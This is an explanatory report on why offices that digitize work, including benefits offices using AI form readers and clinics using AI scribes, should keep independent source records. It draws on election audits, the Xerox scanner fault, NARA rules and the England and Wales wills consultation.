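# Keeping independent records and manual methods after a workflow is fully digitized

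## What an independent record is and why audits need one

An independent record is evidence that the system under audit did not create and cannot alter, and that people can read without that system. When software reads benefit forms and calculates payments, the signed paper form is such a record, and an auditor can use it to check whether the digital file matches what the claimant wrote. Most of the theory comes from elections, but benefits offices now face the same problem because they are bringing AI into work that used to rely on paper. Florida lawmakers have budgeted for an AI system to check eligibility for food benefits, and New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini model on unemployment claims, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

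The *source record* is the paper, recording, specimen or measurement someone used to make the digital record. *Ground truth* is the best available evidence of what was really said, written, present or owed. An auditor checks the system's output against it. The source record often supplies the ground truth, but the two differ if, for example, a claimant puts the wrong rent on her form.

### One form, from envelope to file

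In a hypothetical case, a claimant applies on paper for help with housing costs and writes by hand that she pays £185 a week in rent. The office scans the form, uses an AI model to extract her answers from the image, decides the claim and files the result.

The form can go missing in the post, or arrive without its second page, before anyone scans it. The digital system has no record of a form that nobody scanned. The claimant's own copy would reveal the loss, and so would comparing the number of scanned forms with a tally of envelopes that mailroom staff keep by hand. Polling place officials make the same kind of comparison when they check the number of ballots cast against the number of voters who checked in. NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group*, written for the committee that advises on US voting-machine standards, gives this as a simple example of an audit that compares independent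 records.

A scanner can feed two sheets through together or miss a faint pencil mark. Offices guard against such errors with *validation*, a check that the digital copy is complete and accurate enough to replace its source record, but this check can be narrow. US Social Security payment centres destroy many kinds of form once the image is "clearly readable", under SSA's *Paper Retention Policy for the Paperless Program Service Center (PSC)* (2025), though they keep the forms in initial claims files. A sharp image of page one could pass a legibility test even if page two was never scanned, and only the paper or the claimant could then show that a page was missing.

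Then the model reads the image and returns £135. This is a believable rent, so a check for blank or absurd values doesn't catch it. Vision-language models, which combine image recognition with a language model, are replacing older optical character recognition (OCR) for this work, and some of them tend to produce likely text instead of the text on the page. For *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 one-page documents, printed the results legibly and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. Given "prbolem", a model may return "problem". Traditional OCR and Gemini-3-Flash never restored a scrambled English word to its original form, but Qwen3.5-4B restored 27% of them and olmOCR-2-7B restored 59%. General-purpose models also made more errors on words that the researchers had not altered, at up to 7.3 times the usual rate.

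These words were printed and deliberately scrambled, so the figures are not an error rate for handwritten rents. But they show that a model can override legible text without any sign of an error, and that models differ greatly in how much they do this. The researchers could measure this only because they knew what was on every page.

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), on financial documents, argues that current models have largely solved extraction but lack a reliable way to signal how confident they are in a reading. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) treats a silently wrong value as more dangerous than a missing one, and builds a confidence score from two structurally different readings of the same document. On a set of invoices, 99.1% of the fields in the top confidence band were right. The score is useful for deciding which fields a person should check, but about nine in every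 thousand fields in the top band were still wrong, and an office would approve that group without looking.

Error reports cannot replace an independent record. Social Security Scotland uses an AI form reader for two disability benefits. *Issues relating to AI Document Understanding and Client Advisor Knowledge Assist systems* (Social Security Scotland, 2025) includes the agency's error report, which lists 80 items with a problem extracting fields and three PDF files that the software could not read. The agency had logged no incidents and found no complaints. All 83 entries are failures that the software detected. If it had misread £185 as £135 without flagging the error, the report would not list it, so we cannot tell from the report whether there were many such errors or none.

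At the decision step, the same underpayment can result from the software applying the wrong rule or using the wrong rent. An auditor who recalculates the award from the stored data will find the wrong rule but not the wrong rent, because the recalculation also starts from £135.

Finally, the office files the case, perhaps under the wrong person, and the retention period begins. DWP (2026) requires staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to destroy scanned paper within four weeks, with longer periods for a few services, and sets a standard period of 24 months for records that support a decision. If the claimant notices the £135 in a letter three months later, the scanned image is probably the best evidence left. If the office had kept only the extracted answers, it would have only her account to check them against.

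### Records, backups, logs and fallbacks

Each of the three conditions in the definition prevents one way an error could go undetected. A record that the system created can contain the system's own mistake. If the system can alter a record, a later fault can change it to match the wrong answer. If people need the system to read the record, they see whatever the system displays. NIST describes this last problem in voting, where a voter who reviews an electronic vote on a screen cannot tell whether the tally will interpret the stored vote as the screen does.

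Whether a record is independent depends on which part of the system is under audit. The scanned image of the rent form is independent of the AI model if the model cannot write to the image store and staff can open the image in an ordinary viewer, but it is not independent of the scanner. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes the department's letter-reading service, which covers about 25,000 scanned letters a day and lists people who may need urgent help, with a reference to the image so that staff can check it themselves. This lets staff catch a misreading, but not a page that was never scanned.

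Running a second AI model over the same image helps less than it seems to. It exposes an error when the two models disagree, but models that share an expectation can make the same error. NIST raised this concern about voting software, noting that two people can check each other, whereas separately developed programs may share components and fail together. The same argument plausibly applies to models trained on similar text.

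Three other things often pass for an independent record.

| | In the benefits office | What it is good for | Does it meet the three conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent record | The signed paper form | Showing whether the software misread an answer | Yes |
| Backup copy | A nightly copy of the claims database | Restoring data after damage or deletion | No, it repeats what the system created |
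| Audit log | A list of times, users and model versions for each claim | Tracing what happened to a claim, and in what order | No, the system writes it |
| Fallback | Caseworkers who can still process a claim from paper | Keeping payments going when the software fails | It is a way of working, so the conditions do not apply |

An *audit log* is the system's own record of what it did, but it doesn't show whether the system read the input correctly. Once other evidence has exposed an error, the log can show which model version handled the form and which other forms were processed the same way. A *fallback* is an older method that an office keeps in working order for when the digital system fails. It does not replace records, because a team that can process new claims by hand still cannot settle last year's claims if nobody kept the forms.

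People also trust cryptographic protection too much. It can show that a stored file hasn't changed, but not that the file was correct to begin with. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different fingerprint. The office stores the file together with its fingerprint, and years later an auditor calculates the fingerprint again. If the two match, then for practical purposes nobody has changed the file. But the test doesn't use what the claimant originally wrote, so the fingerprints will match even if the claimant wrote 185 and the system stored 135.

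NIST makes the same point about digital signatures on votes, and adds that duplicate electronic records allow recovery from damage but not from misrecording. Still, if the office hashes the scanned image and keeps the hash somewhere the system cannot reach, it can detect any later change to the image, which brings the image closer to meeting the condition about alteration.

### Software independence

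Once the benefits office relies on *y* alone, it lacks a property that election researchers call software independence. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, call a voting system software-independent if an undetected error in its software cannot cause "an undetectable change or error in an election ...". Such a system may still contain errors that nobody has found, but other evidence could expose their effect on the result.

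If a touch-screen voting machine stores votes only in memory and its software records a vote for the wrong candidate, a recount adds up the same wrong records. An optical scanner's software can be just as faulty, but the scanner reads paper ballots that voters filled in by hand, so officials can count the paper and compare. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, sums up this approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system", because proving complex software correct is effectively impossible. *Software Independence*, VotingWorks' documentation for a current system, follows the same reasoning, since voters mark the paper by hand and no software takes part in making the record.

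A paper record that the voting machine prints can also qualify as independent if the voter checks it before casting the vote. This relaxes the condition that the system did not create the record, so the record's independence depends entirely on the voter's check. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) cites considerable evidence that voters rarely look at such printouts.

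Rivest and Wack also distinguish detecting an error from correcting it. A system is *strongly* software-independent if officials can correct the outcome without rerunning the election, for instance because the paper is legally the official ballot. It is *weakly* software-independent if the paper can only show that something went wrong. For a benefits office, the equivalent of rerunning the election would be asking claimants to fill in their forms again, perhaps about what they paid two years ago.

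Software independence guarantees less than its name suggests. Jamroga and colleagues stress that it holds only relative to audits that are legal and practical, and that an election run on a verifiable system still has to be verified. In their thought experiment, auditors inspect every scanned ballot but compare only one, chosen at random, with its paper original. If faulty software has altered 2% of the scans, this audit has a 2% chance of detecting the problem, yet the system meets the definition because detection is possible. An office that reviews thousands of images but rarely checks the paper has much the same problem. People can also lose, replace or forge paper records. Some election officials told the NIST group that the costs of software independence were hard to justify when paper voting had long had comparable risks. Many computer scientists answered that it is inherently harder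 to convince an observer that an electronic record is correct and will remain so than a paper one.

The same logic applies to other workflows, but the evidence is usually weaker. A voter who marks a ballot knows the right answer and sees the record while making it. The handwritten rent form comes close to that. With most office records, such as a caseworker's note of a phone call or a figure that a clerk copied from a meter, nobody who knew the facts checked the record at the time. An audit against the source record can therefore show that it was copied faithfully even though it was wrong from the start.

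Unlike election auditors, the office can check a record with the person it describes, because claimants have names and addresses, although their memories fade and they have a stake in the answer. NIST notes that only the voter can confirm how they voted, and after voters leave the building, no audit can detect a vote that the system recorded consistently but wrongly.

However, a benefits office also differs from an election in having a separate outcome for every claimant. An election's single outcome can be right even when the tally is slightly off, but a benefits error too small to change any total can still leave someone unable to pay the rent.

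### Three questions an audit can ask

To check whether the system got the case of the woman with the £185 rent right, somebody needs evidence about her case: the form, an image of it, her own copy or her landlord's records. Statistics about the system can't answer the question, because even if the model is right 99% of the time, her form may be in the other 1%.

To measure how often the system is wrong, auditors need records, in any form, from a sample of cases that nobody chose because they looked suspicious. They also need ground truth for every case in the sample. Complaints and error logs meet neither requirement. An office that wants to destroy most of its paper can keep a *retained sample*, a randomly chosen share of source records for later checking. To judge the sample, it also needs a *reference method*, a trusted procedure, often manual, for assessing the results of a faster one.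 For example, two caseworkers could read each form separately and then settle their differences.

Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the US food-benefit programme had a national payment error rate of 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, counting both over- and underpayments. Most states with rates of 6% or more will eventually have to pay part of the benefits themselves, and several have bought AI tools to find errors. So it matters what reviewers compare payments with. An office that measured its errors against its own extracted data would get a flattering rate however many mistakes the model made.

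The older method's accuracy needs to be measured too, since people also make mistakes. *Employees Did not Accurately Process 38 Percent of Critical Payments* (2026), an audit by the Social Security Administration's inspector general, covers payments that staff start in urgent cases, such as a missing monthly benefit. In fiscal year 2023, staff handled about 44,000 of these payments correctly and about 27,000 incorrectly. An AI system that got 10% of them wrong would be a large improvement, but nobody could know that without the staff's error rate.

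To tell whether a digitized workflow has become worse, an auditor needs two measurements made in the same way at different times, and the earlier one must already exist. *Dual running*, in which an office runs the old and new systems on the same cases for a time and compares the results, can supply that earlier measurement. Some offices begin without one. Social Security Scotland set no formal targets or benchmarks for judging its form reader, according to its *Reports and assessments relating to AI Document Understanding* (2025).

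GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that a senior US veterans' benefits official credited AI-assisted tools with raising claim accuracy to 93.95%, the best twelve-month figure in two years. Changes in staffing, rules or the mix of claims could also have affected accuracy over that time. To separate the effect of the tools, an agency would need a *holdout set*, a randomly chosen group of cases that staff handle without the AI.

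All of this evidence takes space, staff time or money to keep, so an office that has just digitized its work has an obvious reason to stop keeping it. Once the source records or the manual methods are gone, can anyone still find out whether a particular case was right, how often the system is wrong, or whether it has become worse?

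## Destroying paper originals after scanning

Between about 2005 and 2013, many Xerox office machines could replace one number with another while scanning a page, and the scan still looked clean. David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, discovered the fault on 24 July 2013 and documented it in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. He had switched off text recognition, so the errors were in the image itself. An office that destroys its paper after scanning relies on that image as its best remaining evidence.

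### How a scanner can turn a 6 into an 8

A page of printed text mostly repeats the same few dozen shapes. JBIG2, a file format for black-and-white images, saves space by letting software store a shape once and use it many times. As Kriesel explains it, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The software cuts the page image into small patches, typically about one character each.
2. It compares the patches and groups those that look alike.
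3. It stores one patch for each group and discards the rest.
4. It notes every position where a member of the group stood.
5. When someone opens the file, the viewer draws the stored patch at all of those positions.

Step 2 can introduce errors. At 200 dots per inch, a digit in 7-point type is only about 14 pixels tall, and a 6 differs from an 8 by only a few pixels. If the software compares digits too loosely, it groups a 6 with the 8s, discards it, and later draws an 8 in its place. That 8 is copied from elsewhere on the same page, so it has the right typeface and sharp edges, and the reader sees no smudge or blur that would suggest an error.

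JBIG2 can be used without this risk. In its lossless mode, the software also stores the difference between each character and the patch that replaces it, and the viewer uses that difference to restore the 6. The lossy mode leaves out this correction. Kriesel could not see Xerox's source code, but he concluded that the machines had skipped the correction, and he blames that mistake rather than the format.

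### Finding the fault and proving it

Kriesel scanned a construction plan with the floor area of each room printed in a small box. The scan showed about 22 square metres for one room and 14 for a much larger room next to it. When he looked closely, he found wrong numbers in three places. A WorkCentre 7535 produced the same wrong numbers every time, while a WorkCentre 7556 produced different ones in each of three scans. An office that scanned every page twice on the 7535 and compared the results would therefore have missed the errors.

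In another scan, already several weeks old, a 65 in a cost table had become an 85. Someone noticed because the figures in such tables normally rise from one line to the next. In both cases, people could detect the error from the surrounding numbers, but many office records have no such context. If a landlord's printed statement shows a weekly rent of £165 and the scan shows £185, a reader of the scan probably won't notice the error, because £185 is also an ordinary rent.

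Kriesel then printed sheets of numbers in 7-point Arial, scanned them, and compared the scans with the originals. Many sixes had turned into eights, while the sixes around them were correct.

Xerox's support staff had never heard of the problem, but they reproduced it. On 6 August a Xerox vice president told Kriesel that the company knew its "normal" compression setting could substitute characters, and that the manuals mentioned this. Xerox advised customers to use the factory setting, called "higher", but Kriesel reproduced the fault with that setting at 300 dots per inch. He reports in *Xerox scanning issue fully confirmed, indeed software bug* that Xerox told him on 12 August that a software bug affected all the compression modes.

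In a document for customers dated 13 August, Xerox (2013) called substitution "unlikely" for normal office documents at the factory settings. It associated the problem with "stress documents", pages with features such as small type, stray pixels or a history of repeated scanning. Kriesel objects that the machines also changed characters that were small but perfectly readable. Neither account gives an error rate, so readers cannot use them to estimate how many documents changed.

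According to reseller data, hundreds of thousands of machines were affected. Xerox began releasing patches on 22 August, but it sold through resellers and had no central list of customers, so it was unclear how many machines ever received one. The companies that wrote to Kriesel about their own archives wanted to avoid publicity, which may be one reason so little is known about the damage.

Kriesel could prove the fault because he had pages whose contents he could check. Xerox also asked him to test its software fix on his originals. With only the files, an expert could have shown that a scan used lossy pattern matching and perhaps where it reused an image patch, but not what the original showed there. Kriesel concludes that such scans have no legal value, even if nobody has found an error in them. He describes his legal reasoning as amateurish, and it probably goes too far. A court can weigh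 such a scan together with other evidence, although the scan alone cannot settle a dispute about a digit.

The patch corrected only future scans. Offices could rescan any paper they still had, but those that had destroyed the originals were left with up to eight years of images they could neither trust nor correct.

### When an AI model reads the scan

AI models that transcribe documents can make errors that are just as hard to see in the output, as tests by Lee and colleagues and by Kumar showed. But a transcription model doesn't change the scanned image, so the office can transcribe it again later with a better model. The Xerox machines altered the image, so only the paper, or a copy made some other way, could show the error.

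The two kinds of fault can also hide each other. Suppose a scanner turns 65 into 85 and an AI model then reads the image. The model returns 85, which matches the image but not the paper. A second reading, as in Kumar's confidence score, would also return 85, and a staff member who checked the extracted value against the image would approve it.

A model that favours likely text might even remove evidence of a scanning error. If the scanner changed a 65 to an 85 in a column that should rise steadily, the model might write 65. That would be correct, but it would hide the scanner's error from anyone who read only the transcript. This is speculation, because Lee and colleagues measured the effect on scrambled words, not columns of figures.

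### Who decides in the United States

Congress amended the Federal Records Act in 2014 to make the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) set standards for digitising records "with a view to the disposal of the original records". The main motive was cost. In Memorandum M-19-21, issued in June 2019, NARA and the White House budget office said the government was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on paper and other non-digital records.

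M-19-21 gave agencies until 31 December 2022 to manage all their permanent records electronically. A second memorandum, M-23-07, moved the deadline to 30 June 2024 (NARA, *Federal Agency Records Management 2024 Annual Report*). The standard for scanning permanent paper records appeared only in May 2023, after the first deadline had passed. Potter (2026) calculates in a newsletter article, *Who Validates the Validator?*, that agencies had just under thirteen months between the standard taking effect and the second deadline.

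Federal regulations treat temporary and permanent records separately. Temporary records are those an agency may destroy after a set period, and they make up most of what the government holds. Subpart D of 36 CFR 1236 sets the rules for digitizing them. According to eCFR's *Digitizing Temporary Federal Records* (2019), the digital copy must contain all the information and every page of the source record. The agency must be able to use the copy for every purpose the paper served, including as evidence of a transaction. It must also protect the copy from unauthorised changes and be able to find it throughout the retention period.

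The agency designs its own validation process, documents it, and may then destroy the paper without asking NARA. NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about Digitizing Temporary Records* (2023) adds that the process must check for easily forgotten items such as envelopes and sticky notes. Subpart D does not prescribe a file format or a type of compression. A scan with substituted digits would violate the requirement to capture all the information, but the error could go unnoticed. NARA suggests that agencies consider the stricter rules for permanent records if they will keep a temporary record for more than 30 years or are likely to need it in court.

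Subpart E of NARA's *Federal Records Management* (2023) covers permanent records, those that will eventually go to the National Archives. Agencies must scan modern printed paper at 300 pixels per inch or more, in greyscale or colour. At the start of each working day, staff scan a reference target, a chart of known greys, colours and dimensions, and measure the result with software. They confirm that every file opens and has the right format. They also inspect a random sample of at least ten records or 10% of each batch, whichever is larger, unless they adopt another statistically valid plan.

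If 1% or more of the inspected records fail the image-quality criteria, staff must find the cause, correct or rescan the affected records, and inspect again. If fewer than 1% fail, they must still find the cause and correct the records. They must also compare the scans with the paper to verify that they captured all of the content. When the project ends, different staff validate it.

General Records Schedule 4.5 gives all federal agencies standing authorisation to destroy paper originals after scanning. NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 4.5, Digitizing Records* (updated November 2026) explains that under item 010 an agency may destroy source records once it has validated that the scans meet the standards. The schedule does not cover permanent records from before 1950, records whose physical form has value of its own, or media, such as film, for which NARA has no standard yet. Agencies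 should also ask their lawyers whether an appeal, benefits claim or lawsuit is a reason to keep the paper longer.

The agency that scans the records also decides whether the scans are good enough. Many commenters on the draft of subpart E objected to this, and some called the likelihood that agencies would follow the requirements before destroying paper "negligible". They also expected underfunded agencies to choose the cheapest and fastest method. NARA refused to approve projects in advance. It pointed to its inspections and annual reporting, and said it had built the lessons of the microfilm era into the standard.

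NARA has a larger role when agencies scanned permanent records before the standard existed and the scans fall short of it. Under item 011 of the schedule, the agency keeps the paper until NARA has accepted legal custody of the digital files. NARA's April 2025 draft, *GRS 4.5, Digitizing Records* (2025), argues that making agencies rescan everything would not serve them or the taxpayer. As an outside body, NARA checks whether the files are complete and accessible before the agency destroys the paper. The agency is still responsible for comparing the files with the paper.

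### Could these checks have caught the Xerox fault?

Subpart E would keep this fault out of permanent records. JBIG2 is not among the formats and compression methods that NARA accepts, and NARA does not allow pure black-and-white scans. Germany's federal information security office went further and banned JBIG2 for archiving in March 2015, according to Kriesel. Both rules came after his discovery, so an agency that had scanned to a high standard in 2008 would have had no reason to avoid the format.

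The other checks are designed to catch different problems. The daily target contains greys, colours and a scale, while the Xerox fault appeared on pages with many small, similar characters. A machine could reproduce the target perfectly and still turn 65 into 85 on the next page. NARA doesn't require a sheet of small printed numbers like Kriesel's, which would be a much better test for this fault and would add one page a day.

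People who inspect the sample check for problems with brightness, cropping, missing pixels and the like. A scan that clearly shows an 8 where the paper has a different digit has none of these defects. Comparing the scan with the paper could reveal the error if the reviewer reads the numbers and doesn't just confirm that all the pages are there. Even then, if two records in a batch of 1,000 contain an altered digit, a 10% sample has only about a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

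For permanent records, agencies must record the scanner's make, model and software version for each image. If a scanner fault came to light in 2033, an agency could use these details to list every file from the affected machines within hours, whereas Xerox in 2013 could not even list its customers. But if the paper had been destroyed, the agency could only mark those files as doubtful.

NARA also discusses an agency that scanned its records badly, rescanned them properly, and now wants to delete the first set. If staff used the poor scans to decide who was eligible for a benefit, the agency may need to keep them for a while so that it can later check what the staff saw. The same reasoning applies if an AI model read the poor scans. Anyone investigating why the model returned £135 will need the image it received, because a cleaner scan made a year later may not reproduce the mistake.

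### What agencies have done

Few figures exist on how well agencies validate their scans, and most come from the agencies themselves. In NARA's annual report for 2024, 86% of agencies said they used the digitisation standards and 71% said they had a process for validating the results. If both figures cover the same agencies, at least 15% used the standards without having such a process. Potter rightly points out that the question did not measure how rigorous the processes were, and that the gap doesn't show that any agency destroyed paper without validating the scans.

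The same report gives reasons to treat such answers with caution. When NARA checked an unrelated answer, about the schedule for electronic messages, it found 47% of the agencies concerned had answered incorrectly. And 97% of the senior officials responsible for records said they protected them against unauthorised destruction and loss, but NARA handled 86 such cases at 47 agencies that year.

One of the older cases in NARA's *Unauthorized Disposition of Federal Records* is an allegation that the US Patent and Trademark Office had destroyed permanent paper trademark records after digitising them. NARA opened the case in April 2021 and closed it in April 2024 as "Founded". The entry does not mention any defect in the scans. The office was at fault because it destroyed permanent records without authority, and NARA could not recover them.

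In another founded case, the Air Force lost personnel records, including discharge papers, at a base in Montana, possibly while staff were entering the paper records into a digital system. NARA also looked into a report that Customs and Border Protection's trade office had scanned and destroyed records while their schedule was still awaiting approval, but closed that case as "Unfounded".

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already destroyed paper originals when the new scanning standard was issued. Potter cites the commission's *Senior Agency Official for Records Management Report* for 2023, in which it explained that it had held permission since 1999 to scan permanent records and destroy the originals. It had digitised more than four million records this way and said it could not scan them again. NARA staff had assured the commission that the old permission would protect it, but the new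 guidance did not mention agencies in that position. In the same report, the commission answered "Yes" when asked whether it would meet the 2024 deadline.

The commission followed the rules of the time, and nothing suggests that these four million scans are bad. But if someone finds a fault in the equipment it used in, say, 2004, the commission won't be able to check the scans against the originals to see which are affected, because the originals are gone.

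### Waiting periods and outside approval

Other governments add steps after scanning and before the paper is destroyed. Queensland Government's *Dispose of source records* tells public bodies in that Australian state to finish their quality checks first, and a chief executive or authorised delegate must endorse the destruction. The endorsement makes a senior person responsible, though that person will normally rely on the same checks.

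New South Wales recommends that public offices wait at least six months before destroying paper they have scanned, and it protects records of archival value from before 1980. A waiting period gives ordinary users time to find errors that the inspectors missed. If the claimant with the £185 rent noticed the error after three months, an office with a six-month wait would still have her form, but the UK Department for Work and Pensions would not under its four-week rule.

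Six months is still short compared with the life of the Xerox fault. If an office had scanned the same number of pages every month for eight years, it would have had the following share of the paper left on the day the fault came to light:

| Rule | When the paper can go | Paper left after an eight-year fault |
|---|---|---|
| US, temporary records | After the agency's own validation | No guaranteed amount |
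| US, permanent records that meet the standard | After validation by separate staff | No guaranteed amount |
| US, older permanent scans below the standard | After NARA accepts the digital files | Depends on the date of transfer |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions | Within four weeks, for most services | About 1% at most |
| New South Wales | After six months, as a recommended minimum | About 6% |

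With even 6% of the paper originals, the office could have compared those pages with their scans and estimated how often its machines changed a number. But it could not have corrected the scans of the other 94%. The surviving paper would also all have come from the last few months, so the office would have learned little from it about a machine it replaced in 2010.

According to Potter, France, the Netherlands and Spain require a decision from an external archival authority, tied to the physical record, before anyone may destroy it. An archivist with no stake in storage costs is better placed to refuse, and this requirement might well have stopped the Patent and Trademark Office. But outside approval would not by itself have caught the Xerox fault. Before July 2013, an archivist who examined a WorkCentre scan would have seen sharp, complete pages, and would have found the error only by comparing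 an affected number on the scan with the same number on the paper.

These checks at scanning time catch missing pages, bad focus and known hazards, which are worth catching and probably far more common than unknown faults. But they can't be relied on to reveal a fault that nobody knows to look for. To find out years later whether a newly discovered fault affected its records, an office needs some of the paper scanned at the time.

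### The wills of England and Wales

The British government publicly proposed destroying the paper wills that people in England and Wales submit for probate, the legal process for administering a dead person's estate. The archive goes back to 1858. It holds some 110 million documents and costs about £4.5 million a year, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Storage and retention of original will documents* (2025). This is roughly 4 pence per document per year, or about £1 over 25 years.

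In December 2023 the ministry suggested destroying the paper after 25 years and keeping only digital copies, except for the wills of famous people. That wait would have been far longer than any in the table, and three times as long as the Xerox fault went unnoticed.

The best argument for the plan is that the cost of keeping the paper never ends and the archive grows every year, while the legal need for most of it fades because disputes about a will usually arise when the estate is being settled. Lawyers were more willing than historians to accept a digital copy of equivalent quality, at least once a long period for challenges had passed. They disagreed about how long that period should be, suggesting anything from 12 to 125 years. The paper is also exposed to fire and flood, which is a reason to make a digital copy but not to destroy the original.

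The most practical argument against destroying the originals came from people who had already ordered digital copies. Some had received copies with missing or blurred features and got better ones when they asked again, which was possible only because someone could go back to the paper. Respondents told the Ministry of Justice that once the paper is gone, mistakes can no longer be corrected.

Lawyers added that an expert can test the ink and paper of a suspicious will but not of a scan, and that the law sets no time limit on claims that a will is fraudulent. Such claims are rare after 25 years, but they do occur. Better scanning would not answer this objection, because the evidence is in the physical ink and paper.

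The ministry's £4.5 million saving was also uncertain. Respondents asked what it would cost to digitise the older wills, and the Society of Trusts and Estates Practitioners wanted a full cost-benefit analysis before any reform. At an illustrative 50 pence per document, scanning the whole archive would cost £55 million, or about twelve years of the present storage bill, not counting the cost of storing and maintaining the digital files.

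The plan to spare famous people's wills did not help. Respondents named Mary Seacole and Alan Turing, whose achievements were fully recognized only long after they died. An office that tries to keep only the important paper has a similar problem, since it cannot know when it scans which records someone will later dispute or which scanner will turn out to have been faulty. Choosing at random which paper to keep at least does not require predicting this.

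Almost 1,600 people and organisations responded, and a large majority opposed any destruction. Many were family historians, so the responses do not measure general public opinion. On 8 January 2025 the government announced that it would keep the paper wills and look for other ways to cover the cost, such as fees for inspecting them. It made this decision largely because of the wills' value as historical records, and said it still had an open mind on whether a digital copy is legally equivalent to the original. A benefits office storing old rent forms could not count on similar public support, and would have to justify the expense by the errors that the paper might reveal.

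## Deleting the recordings behind AI-written notes and reports

A clinic that deletes the recording of a visit has only a note that an AI model drafted and a doctor signed, whereas an office that scans a form and destroys the paper still has an image of the original. About 30% of US doctors use AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the medical note, according to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article. Some police departments use similar software to draft reports from body-camera audio.

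### From conversation to signed note

An AI scribe typically works in four steps:

1. A microphone in the room picks up the conversation.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript.
3. A language model condenses the transcript into a draft note.
4. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, and the signed note goes into the medical record.

Mistakes can enter at steps 2 and 3, and different records are needed to find them. If a patient says she takes 15 milligrams of a drug and the transcript has 50, the draft will repeat the 50, and only the audio can show that the transcription was wrong. If the transcript is right but the model misinterprets it, the transcript is enough to reveal the mistake. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of a bill on police reports, recounts such a case from a legislative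 hearing. An AI scribe described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. Anyone with the transcript could spot this, but a doctor who later read only the note would see nothing odd.

The best-known case of deletion involves Nabla, a company whose scribe used OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that Nabla estimated the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. Whisper sometimes invented text. Professors Allison Koenecke and Mona Sloane examined thousands of short recordings from a research archive and judged nearly 40% of the inventions harmful or concerning. In one transcript, Whisper had made up a medication, "hyperactivated antibiotics". Nobody could check Nabla's transcripts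 against the recordings in this way, because the company erased the audio for "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

Nabla still doesn't keep audio. Its software processes the sound in small chunks and discards each one, so a full recording never exists. By default, it keeps transcripts and notes for 14 days. The one exception is material that users submit as feedback. Microsoft keeps audio and transcripts from its Dragon Copilot scribe for up to 90 days. Nurses who use it can read the transcript but cannot play the recording, according to Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs*. Heidi lets customers choose to keep transcripts for 1 to 90 days, according to its *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?* UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, as the Oman Observer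 article reports, and UCSF Health deletes recordings within 30 days.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they need the material to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Staff must pause deletion if the patient asks for a copy.

US hospitals seem to have settled on deletion without much public discussion. In December 2025 Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan published "Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?" in the New England Journal of Medicine. According to a patient group's summary, *AI Medical Scribes*, they wrote that most US institutions, and perhaps all, delete the transcripts once the doctor has finalised the note. Many hospitals never receive the audio from the vendor. Hospitals don't publish their policies, so this is an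 informed impression from conversations with colleagues and in research and legal networks, not a survey. Goodman and Morgan attribute the practice mainly to fear of malpractice suits. A hospital that deletes on this schedule no longer has the transcript when a patient's lawyer would typically file a claim. Some vendors, however, keep deidentified transcripts and audio to build new products.

### Error rates from studies that kept the conversation

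Measuring a scribe's errors requires comparing its notes with what people said. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. No real patients took part. The largest group was recorded UK consultations between real clinicians and actors, and the researchers wrote 40 others themselves. They had a transcript of every conversation.

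AI models searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each important candidate, and a third broke ties. 618 findings survived, with at least one in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no access to patient records, which a hospital's system would often supply. Excluding invented identities and dates, which those records might have prevented, 24.8% of the notes had at least one finding.

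Notes from two of the three products described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. In one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note still contained an examination section describing the patient's rash. Someone reading the note later would assume a doctor had seen the rash.

AI models did most of the checking, and clinicians reviewed some of their findings. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings in a blind sample, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. The physician also judged that nine important candidate errors the models had rejected were real, so the count probably leaves out some mistakes. The main reviewing model confirmed 9.3% of candidates when given a strict instruction and 79.0% when given a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled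 notes contained an error.

Fox and colleagues also summarise earlier work with other designs:

- Asgari and colleagues (2025), a group with ties to a vendor, had 50 doctors annotate 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. They found invented content in 1.47% of the note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences.
- Biro and colleagues (2025) had trainee doctors read scripted visits to two commercial scribes. Reviewers classified 127 errors, and omissions made up 83% of them for one product and 54% for the other.
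- Anderson and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated visits to five scribes, and 76.3% of the errors were omissions.

The 1.47% rate is per sentence and the one-in-three rate is per note, so the two are not directly comparable. If errors occurred independently, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one invented statement. Real errors probably cluster, which would make the share of affected notes smaller.

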